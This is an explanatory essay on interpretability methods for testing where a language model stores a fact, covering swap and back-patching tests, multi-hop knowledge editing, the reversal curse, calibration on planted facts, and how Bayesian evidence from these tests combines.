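To test whether the model uses the stored association in reasoning, a researcher changes the value at the site from Seattle to another city and asks questions whose answers depend on the city. Chicago is a good choice because it is in another state and has one team in the National Football League. As in the earlier swaps, the new value should come from the model's own state for another landmark, such as the Willis Tower. It should be the part of that state that encodes the city, rather than a vector optimised to produce the word "Chicago".

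| Question | Answer before the swap | Answer after it, if the model reasons from the site's city | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of the Space Needle | Seattle | Chicago | The swap failed, or another source outweighs it |
| State in which the Space Needle stands | Washington | Illinois | "Washington": the model gets the state from elsewhere |
| Football team of the Space Needle's city | Seahawks | Bears | "Seahawks": the model gets the city or team from elsewhere; "Chicago": the site may only promote the word |
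| US president when the Space Needle opened | Kennedy | Kennedy | "Nixon": the swap replaced the whole tower with the Willis Tower |
| State in which Seattle lies | Washington | Washington | "Illinois": the swap changed what the model knows about Seattle |

The model has to answer without writing out its reasoning, because written reasoning can draw on other places where the fact is stored. The researcher should also keep only questions that the model answered correctly before the swap, and repeat the swap at matched control sites.

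Shortcuts can cause both false negatives and false positives in this test. Many texts place the Space Needle in Washington State, so the model may link the two directly, without using the city. The answer would then stay "Washington" even if the site stores the city. Conversely, the value taken from the Willis Tower may include its state, so the model could answer "Illinois" without inferring it from "Chicago". Shortcuts are less likely with the football question because few texts link a landmark to a football team.

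One test for shortcuts leaves the connecting step out of the prompt. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. If the model still answers "Paris" when the prompt doesn't mention the country, it may be linking the tower directly to the capital. But when they changed the first fact in such cases in Llama 3 8B, about 65% of the final answers changed accordingly. A right answer to the shortened prompt is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut.

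A stricter check also changes the second fact. The researcher edits the model to place Chicago in Ohio, then repeats the swap. If the model infers the state from the city, it should now place the Space Needle in Ohio, but if it received "Illinois" along with the swapped value, it should still output "Illinois". However, the edit about Chicago may work when a prompt names the city and fail when the model has to infer the city first.

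### Why the second fact may have to be in later layers

For the prompt "The football team of the city where the Space Needle stands is the", researchers call Seattle the bridge entity because it connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. According to Yao and colleagues, the early layers form a representation of Seattle at the end of "the city where the Space Needle stands". The middle layers carry it to the last token of the prompt, along with the information that the question asks for a football team. Later layers then produce "Seahawks".

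They tested the last part of this account by replacing the bridge at the last token. For instance, if France is replaced with China, the model should answer "renminbi" when asked for the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country. Such replacements changed the answer as predicted in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the second relation, such as "currency" with "capital", did so in about 55% of cases in both models.

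Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, found neurons in GPT-J that respond to the bridge and activate other neurons, one or two layers later, that write the answer. Silencing the 100 most important bridge neurons in layer 16 reduced performance on two-step questions by 46%, and doing the same in layer 18 reduced it by 62%.

This order matters because a transformer runs each layer only once per token. Suppose an MLP at layer 5 links Seattle to the Seahawks. A prompt that names Seattle gives this MLP the key it needs. In the two-step question, the city may not enter the residual stream until layer 10, after layer 5 has run. The model then needs the link in a later layer too.

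The same applies to the association between the Space Needle and Seattle. If a question describes the tower without naming it, the tower is the bridge, and the model has to identify it before looking up its city. An early site might supply the city when the prompt names the tower but not when the prompt only describes it.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions that used only 95% of those facts. The model eventually learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from the 95%. Its accuracy stayed near chance if the second fact came from the remaining 5%, even though it could state that fact when asked directly.

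They propose that the lower layers had already found the answer to a direct question by layer 5, so the upper layers learned only to turn it into an output and got no practice in looking up those facts from a bridge. To test a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained a version that runs the same four layers twice. It was right in 97% of cases where only the second fact came from the 5%, and in 84% where both did. A fact can therefore be useless in a two-step question because the layers that can look it up run before the model has found the bridge.

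Larger models also fail often without any edit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and most were close to random guessing on a simple two-step question about birth years. In Llama 3 8B, Yao and colleagues found the bridge at the last token in 68% of the questions that the model answered correctly, and it first appeared there at layer 13 of 32 on average. When the question used a second fact that the model knew but never managed to apply, they found the bridge there in only 18% of cases, and it first appeared at layer 21 on average.

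The step-by-step account fits longer questions less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded the internal states of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four steps. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge, which became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal for two-step questions, which are therefore the safer choice for a storage study.

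### Edits that the model repeats but doesn't use

Two benchmarks from 2023 made this problem prominent. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* reported that leading editing methods often fail to change the facts that follow from an edited fact. MQuAKE contains questions that depend on an edited fact and take two to four reasoning steps to answer. Edited models could usually state the new fact but often failed these questions.

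He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used MQuAKE to test how the depth of a ROME edit affects reasoning. They edited GPT-J at different layers and grouped questions by whether they needed the new fact in the first or second reasoning step. They also inserted the same fact into several layers at once. They measured specificity on CounterFact as the share of comparable facts for which the model still preferred the original answer.

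| Layers edited | Two-step accuracy, new fact needed first | Two-step accuracy, new fact needed second | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The single-layer results fit the account of depth, since early edits work better when the model needs the new fact first and late edits work better when it needs the fact second. Part of the decline in the first column occurs simply because edits at layer 20 often failed even on a rephrased direct question. Dividing two-step accuracy by accuracy on the direct question removes much of this effect. The ratio still falls from 31% at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20 when the model needs the fact first, and rises from 5% to 36% when it needs the fact second.

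Inserting the fact into six layers instead of layer 5 alone raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. He et al. argue that more copies give the model more chances to retrieve the fact at a suitable depth. I think the evidence for this is weak. The whole gain came from questions that use the new fact in the second step, where the right answer is the inserted object itself. After six insertions, the model also favored the inserted object for 83% of comparable subjects, so it could often give the right answer without combining the two facts. Its accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 75% to 50%, which should have made real two-step reasoning harder.

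The model can also give the edited object itself instead of the right answer. When the new fact came first and the edit was at layer 5, barring the object as a final answer raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121. In the Space Needle test, the equivalent error would be answering "Chicago" when asked for the football team. This would show that the site affects the output, but it is a different failure from "Seahawks", so the researcher should record each wrong answer as well as the total.

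Yao and colleagues found a similar gap between recall and use. After ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, the model answered 86.8% of MQuAKE's single-step questions correctly but only 17.6% of the multi-step ones. Their method, CaKE, trains small changes across all layers on exercises that require the new fact. In one exercise, the model is given the page of a book on which each country appears and must find the page for a person's country of citizenship. CaKE raised multi-step accuracy to 57.3%.

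Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, questions how much of this improvement is reasoning. When the answer was the inserted object, ordinary fine-tuning already succeeded in 81–89% of cases. Shi also selected 213 questions in which the new object was only the bridge, an intermediate step towards an answer the model knew before the edit. Fine-tuning scored about 30% on these and CaKE 27–34%, while the unedited models scored 51–54% on the same questions with their original facts. Only questions of this second kind properly test whether a model uses the stored association in reasoning.

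Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tried changing the route as well as the presumed store. Their method, MCircKE, finds the connections that matter for a multi-step question and trains small changes only in the parts of the model they involve. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 61.5% on direct questions and 12.5% on multi-step ones, while MCircKE scored 73.9% and 49.0%. They compared different sets of components in GPT-2 Large:

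| Components trained | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| The whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| Random connections, equal in number to the circuit | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| The circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that an edit has to repair the routing as well as the storage. But the model already had a route for the original fact, and that route should still work if an edit put the new object in the same place and the same form as the old one. The need for new routing may mean that MLP edits store something different from what the model normally stores. The comparison also somewhat favours the circuit, because the researchers found it using the original version of the multi-step question.

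### Wrong site or right site at one depth

Suppose that after the swap the model places the Space Needle in Chicago but still names the Seahawks as its city's team. The site may be wrong, and the swap changed the direct answer while the model kept getting the city from elsewhere. Or the site may store the city but supply it too late for the model to look up the team. The overall score is the same under both explanations.

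Back-patching can help distinguish a site that is too late from one that is wrong. It copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so the layers in between can process it again. Yao and colleagues used it to repair many two-step failures. For a late site, the researcher could copy the vector from just after it back into the middle layers. If the model then outputs the Bears, the site had supplied a usable city too late. If it still outputs the Seahawks, the site's depth does not explain the failure, and it is more likely that the site is wrong.

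Testing an early site requires a different version of the experiment, in which the question describes the tower without naming it. Once the model has identified the tower, the researcher copies the resulting vector back to a layer before the site, with and without the swap. If the site stores the fact, the answer should be "Chicago" with the swap and "Seattle" without it. If the answer is "Seattle" both times, the copied vector has let the model retrieve the city through some other site. If the model fails both times, the result is uninformative, because the copied vector may not be in a form the site can use.

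A swap at the right site and depth can still fail because the new value has the wrong form. Shi's experiments suggest that this is common with fine-tuning. Shi took the model's internal state for the new entity from a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and replaced the bridge with it in the middle layers. In fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the 213 questions, phrased as sentences to complete, from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The models could still carry out the second step, but fine-tuning had not given them a bridge they could use.

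The internal states support this interpretation. At the layer where the model finishes reading the bridge, ordinary fine-tuning left the bridge closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before the edit. Shi then added a training objective that makes the bridge resemble the model's own state for the new entity. Accuracy rose to 71%, above the unedited model's 54% on its original facts. This method trains every layer, so it can't locate a fact, but it suggests checking whether the bridge resembles the model's usual state for Chicago after the swap. If it doesn't, a failure on the football question is weak evidence about the site.

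### Reversed questions

A person who knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle can probably name it when asked for a famous tower there. Language models often can't reverse a fact in this way. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) trained models on statements of the form "A is B" and found that the right answer to the reversed question was no more likely than a random one.

One might take such a failure as evidence that the model never stored the fact, but a one-way key–value pair predicts it. In the outer-product memory described earlier, W = vkᵀ returns the value for Seattle, v, when it receives the Space Needle's key, k. A question that names Seattle supplies a different key, s, and the memory returns

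Ws = v(k·s)

If the two keys are unrelated, the output is close to zero. If they overlap, the output still points towards Seattle rather than the tower. Multiplying v by the transpose of W would recover the tower's key, but a transformer doesn't apply the transpose when it answers a question. To get from Seattle to the tower, it needs a second pair with a key for Seattle and a value for the tower, or some other mechanism.

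Edits show the same asymmetry. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that most methods had serious trouble answering questions that reversed the edited fact. Diffusion models can fill in either end of a sentence, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* notes that an update fitted to one key may not respond to the reversed question. Its editing method therefore installs keys from both sides of the statement.

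A model that answers in both directions may still store two associations, one for each direction. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that web text probably contains the most common facts in both orders. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide parts of a statement and make the model predict them. These methods helped with reversed questions only if the model sometimes had to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Otherwise, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they could run the comparison.

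They also compared MLP activity for 20 facts and found that the activity for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A linear classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the difference in activity between a fact and its reverse from some of the differences between separate facts. This is consistent with the model storing a fact and its reverse as two entries, although the test could have missed a nonlinear link between them.

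Calderon and colleagues attribute the problem to recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct form and 74% in reverse, but in multiple-choice tests none of the 13 models they studied did worse on reversed questions. They conclude that models store the association in both directions. However, a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so a model could check whether each landmark is in Seattle using only a one-way association from landmark to city.

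If the site stores a one-way association from the Space Needle to Seattle, we should expect an edit there to fail on reversed questions. After the edit swaps Seattle for Chicago, the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for a famous tower in Seattle. That result would count against the claim that the site stores the fact in both directions, but not against the claim that it stores the one-way association.

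## Calibrating the tests and combining their results

Suppose a researcher has run most of these tests on layer 17, with mixed results. To calculate a likelihood ratio for each result, they need to know how often the test passes at sites that store the fact and at sites that don't.

Nobody can measure these rates in an ordinary model, because nobody knows where it stores its facts. Researchers have therefore built models in which they choose in advance which weights will hold a piece of information. They can then check whether a localisation method identifies those weights.

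### Planting text in chosen weights

The simplest approach is to fine-tune a pretrained model on new text while freezing all but a few chosen weights. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this for their INJ benchmark, using four models and 156 sentences. The sentences defined things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and the models had been trained on older text. For each sentence, the researchers chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model could recite the sentence. Each localisation method then tried to identify the trained neurons. The table shows the share of them that each method found in GPT-2 XL when it picked as many neurons as the researchers had trained.

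| Method | How it ranks neurons | 0.1% trained | 1% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns a nearly on–off mask that keeps the sentence intact with few neurons | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| Slimming | Learns a similar mask with intermediate values | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| Zero-out | Removes neurons one at a time | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up estimated effects as activity rises from zero | 13.8% | 4.3% |
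| Activations | Multiplies each neuron's activity by the length of its value vector | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Random choice | | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Because the number of neurons picked equals the number trained, the share of trained neurons found is also the share of picks that are right. With 0.1% of neurons trained, integrated gradients (the method behind "knowledge neurons") picked 13.8% of the trained neurons and about 0.086% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 160. Even so, 86% of the picks were wrong, because only one neuron in a thousand was a true site. With 1% trained, the ratio falls to about 4.4, so a ratio measured in one kind of planted model may be badly wrong for another.

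Some of the misses may not be errors, because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a model needn't rely on every neuron they trained. They suggest that it relies on a larger share of them when fewer are trained, which would help explain the better scores in the 0.1% column.

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, planted information in whole layers instead. They trained four small 12-layer models on text classification tasks in which 15% of the examples had wrong labels, so the model could only memorise them. In a control experiment, they let this task update only two layers, while a second task with correct labels trained the whole model. Two of their methods, replacing layers with ones from a model trained on correct labels and retraining layers on clean examples, identified the right layers almost perfectly. Probes and gradient sizes were less reliable.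 Their top-ranked layer was one of the right two just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

At 60% accuracy, each right layer comes first in 30% of cases on average and each wrong layer does in 4%, a ratio of 7.5. But in Pythia the gradient method barely beat guessing, so its ratio there was close to 1.

### Confining data to chosen weights

A researcher can also plant knowledge while the rest of the model is still learning. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the model use all its weights to make a prediction, but for chosen text it blocks the error signal outside a chosen region, so most of the learning from that text happens in that region.

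The region may learn more than the researchers intended. In a model with 303 million parameters, they confined learning from the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6–18. That coordinate also came to favour "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although they had not confined learning from those words. They call this absorption. Once a region is useful for related text, the model tends to learn related things there too. Absorption helps someone who wants to remove a whole topic, but it makes the model less suitable for calibrating a claim about one fact, because the known site also holds related facts.

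A larger experiment shows that a removal test can fail even at a site where training deliberately placed the knowledge. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Removing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage looked specific to biology only after they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and then on two of the biology texts, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

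Selective gradient masking reduces this problem. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, assign a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer to the target topic. Text labelled as on the topic can't update the other weights in those layers. They switch the assigned weights off while training on some of the remaining text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

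They also measured leakage, the amount of target knowledge that ends up outside the weights assigned to it. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled so that it could update any weight. After training, they deleted the weights assigned to Spanish and worked out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish equally well. In one run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the answer was 965,000, so the leakage was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models.

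Shilov and colleagues assigned biology to a few weights in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then deleted those weights. The model needed 350 steps of further training to return to the normal level in biology, the same number as a model that had not been trained on the articles on biology and related subjects. A model that had gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 50. This is good evidence that most of the biology knowledge had been in the deleted weights.

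Low leakage for a whole topic may still be too much for a single fact. If a leakage of 0.007 applied to a fact stated in 1,000 unlabelled documents, the rest of the model would learn as much about the fact as it would from seven ordinary documents. A calibration study should therefore label every document that states the planted fact, and confirm that the model can't answer questions about it once the site is removed.

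*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the method to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network (the router) sends each token to a few of many MLPs (the experts). Hazardous text updates only designated experts, and other text updates only the original ones, but both update the routers. The model therefore has a known store and a known routing component, and a researcher could use it to check whether a test distinguishes the two.

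The masks can select individual weights. *LACUNA* trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Each group's details could update only their own random 5% of the eligible weights. The paper then made the models unlearn some of the details and checked whether the weights that held them had changed more than the rest.

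For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise of three existing methods had an AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than chance. A method that received the true locations scored 0.915. Yet the first method suppressed the addresses in the model's answers almost as well as the second. Successful unlearning, like a successful edit, is therefore poor evidence of where the information was.

### Memories built from a list of facts

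The location is most certain when researchers calculate the weights themselves. Garcia and colleagues do this for a gated MLP. They fill two matrices, A and G, with random numbers, and turn each key k into a longer vector φ(k) by multiplying the entries of Ak by the matching entries of Gk. The output matrix is then a sum with one term per fact:

B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + …

Each term has rank one, so the researcher knows exactly which part stores each fact. Subtracting a term removes its fact and affects the other facts only to the extent that their keys overlap with its key.

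Such a memory can also work inside a transformer. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to name each book's author using a frozen MLP that already held the answers. They then replaced that MLP with one in which 10% of the facts were different, changing nothing else. On a scale where 1 means that the edited facts changed in every phrasing and the others stayed the same, the new model scored 0.999, and the best existing editing method scored 0.550. The MLPs in that comparison came from ordinary training on a list of facts. With calculated MLPs, the score stayed above 0.98.

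A researcher could build models that fit the rival hypotheses the same way, for instance by putting the Seattle term in two layers, or by having one layer write only the tower's identity and a later one look up the city. A test's pass rates at these sites would show which rivals it can rule out. But the published models have only one layer, and even the most compact construction needs 6–10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to hold the same facts, so facts in a real model are probably more crowded and harder to separate.

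### How natural are planted facts?

Calibration is useful only if a test performs about as well on natural facts as on planted ones, and there is some evidence that it does. Chang and colleagues also ran their five methods on passages that models had memorised in ordinary training, such as poems and software licences. Nobody knows which neurons store these passages, so the researchers removed the neurons each method picked and measured how much of the passage the model forgot. The methods ranked in the same order as on planted text.

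The same experiment showed that removing the neurons a method picks can also damage other memories. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons picked by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on other memorised passages. Removing random neurons reduced accuracy by 0.2 points or less on either. INJ, the test with planted sentences, can't detect this damage because it measures only whether a method finds the right neurons.

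Naturally learned memories also seem to be spread across more layers. When Dankers and Titov let all 12 layers learn the wrong labels, changing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they examined most closely, undoing all of it required changing 7–10 layers. They warn that the near-perfect scores in their control experiment may not carry over, because that experiment froze whole layers, which suits methods that work on whole layers.

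Another difference is that INJ plants sentences for the model to recite, while a fact has to be recalled even when the wording changes. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that a model's memory of a whole paragraph depends on many triggers spread through the text, so it can't be reduced to one place as a single fact might be. It is unclear whether this difference makes INJ too easy or too hard as a test of methods for locating facts.

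A closer match would be to state the planted fact in many phrasings and formats, mixed with ordinary text, and to confine the fact to the type of site named in the claim. If different ways of planting the fact give different likelihood ratios, the cautious choice is the ratio closest to 1.

The number of known sites limits the evidence too. Suppose a test passes at 18 of 20 true sites and 2 of 40 wrong ones. The estimated ratio of the pass rates is 0.90/0.05, or 18. But with only 40 wrong sites, the 95% confidence interval for the false-pass rate runs from 0.6% to 17%, so the ratio could be as low as 5 or as high as 150.

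### A worked case

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher claims that one part of the MLP at layer 17 of a 48-layer model stores the Seattle fact. Before testing, the researcher thinks there is about an even chance that the fact is stored in a single layer, and considers every layer equally likely. The claim therefore starts with a probability of about 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The researcher has calibrated five tests.

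| Test at layer 17 | Result | Probability of this result if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights move towards "Seattle" as the model learns the fact | Pass | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Repeated decompositions agree on the part | Pass | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Removing the part stops recall but spares the control facts | Pass | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| The city can be swapped after the layer but not before it | Pass | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
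| After a swap, the model names the new city's football team | Fail | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

The product of the ratios is 192. Multiplying the starting odds by it gives 192 to 99, a probability of 66%.

This multiplication is valid only if the results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. They aren't independent here, because the removal and swap tests used the same prompts and the same saved activations. If something peculiar to those prompts makes layer 17 look important, it will probably affect both tests. Suppose calibration shows that 50% of the wrong sites that pass the removal test also pass the swap test, compared with 10% of wrong sites in general. For true sites, the corresponding figures are 70% and 60%. Once the site has passed the removal test, passing the swap test multiplies the odds by only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The product falls from 192 to 45, and the probability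 that the claim is true falls from 66% to 31%.

The best way to measure this overlap is to run all the tests at every known site and every wrong one, and count how often each combination of results occurs. Using different prompts for each test should reduce the overlap.

The failed test lowers the probability only from 40% to 31%, because true sites often fail it too, for instance when they supply the city too late for the model to look up the team. If calibration had shown that true sites pass 90% of the time, the same failure would have a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and would lower the probability to 7%.

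If the wrong sites used for calibration are all random neurons, the tests will look better than they are, because random neurons are easier to rule out than serious alternatives such as routing components and components that store information about the whole subject. The calibration should include these alternatives in proportion to how plausible they are.

### Searching many sites

In the worked case, the researcher chose layer 17 before testing it. Suppose they had instead tested all 48 layers and reported the best one. If a wrong layer passes a test 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 48 wrong layers passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. The result "the best layer passed" would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.91, or 1.1.

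Results from every layer are worth much more than a pass at one layer alone. If layer 17 passes and the other 47 fail, that is real evidence for layer 17, but if layers 9 and 30 also pass, layer 17 is no better a candidate than they are. The researcher should therefore report the results for every layer, then repeat the test at the chosen layer with new prompts. Repeating the test guards against a lucky result on the first prompts, but not against layer 17 passing consistently for a reason unrelated to storage.

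Researchers can also mislead themselves by watching a score as results come in and stopping when it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of samples in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) constructs intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks the score. The researcher first declares which prompts and interventions the score will average over, and scales it to run from 0 to 1.

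In the more efficient version of the method, a separate imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average as results arrive. If a value is correct, the gambler betting against it has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The 95% interval therefore excludes every value whose gambler has multiplied the stake by at least 20.

Asiaee applied this to attention heads that complete names in GPT-2 small. Restoring 13 of them after corrupting the prompt recovered 97.2% of the normal behaviour on average. The betting method needed 102 samples to establish that the average was at least 90%, while a simpler method that ignores how much the results vary needed 1,875.

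It also lets the researcher look for failures without biasing the score. If some phrasings seem likely to break the claim, the researcher can test them more often and give each of their results less weight in the average. This worked better for finding failures than for confirming a high score, which in one case took 131 samples instead of 64.

To account for searching many sites, the researcher can divide the permitted error rate by the number of sites. This reduces precision only modestly. With n samples fixed in advance and an error rate of δ per site, a simple interval extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on either side of the estimate. For 2,000 samples per site and an overall error rate of 5%, the interval extends 3.0 percentage points either side when testing one site, 4.3 when testing 48 layers, and 6.4 when testing all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. The main difficulty is the computation needed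 to run 2,000 samples for every neuron.

These intervals apply only to the declared prompts and interventions. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a simplified version of itself while swapping some of their internal values. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Similarly, thousands of prompts built from four templates can give a very narrow interval for the Space Needle without covering the other ways people ask about it.

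### How much to claim

Claims about where a fact is stored vary in strength, and a researcher can publish a weaker claim before gathering the evidence that a stronger one needs. In this table, each claim from the third row on also needs the tests in the rows above it, except the edit in the first row.

| Grade | Claim | Tests it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Editing here changes the answer | The edit works on phrasings that played no part in fitting it |
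| 2 | The answer depends on this site | Removing the site harms recall more than removing matched control sites does, and unrelated facts survive |
| 3 | This site supplies the city | The site's contribution alone restores the answer; the city can be swapped after the site but not before it, with the tower's other attributes unchanged; the swap fails when the site's weights are random |
| 4 | These weights store a link from the tower to Seattle | The weights gained the link as the model learned the fact, and carry it into an earlier checkpoint; repeated decompositions agree on the part; calibrated tests favour the claim over each rival |
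| 5 | The fact is stored here | The site serves several question formats, and answers that depend on the city follow changes at the site |
| 6 | The fact is stored here and nowhere else | Removing the site ends recall in every format, and searches that reliably find planted copies find no others |

The sixth grade always depends on how good the searches are, which can be measured on models with planted copies. If a search that finds 95% of planted copies finds nothing, the chance that a second copy exists falls from, say, 60% to 7%, provided that natural copies are as easy to find as planted ones.
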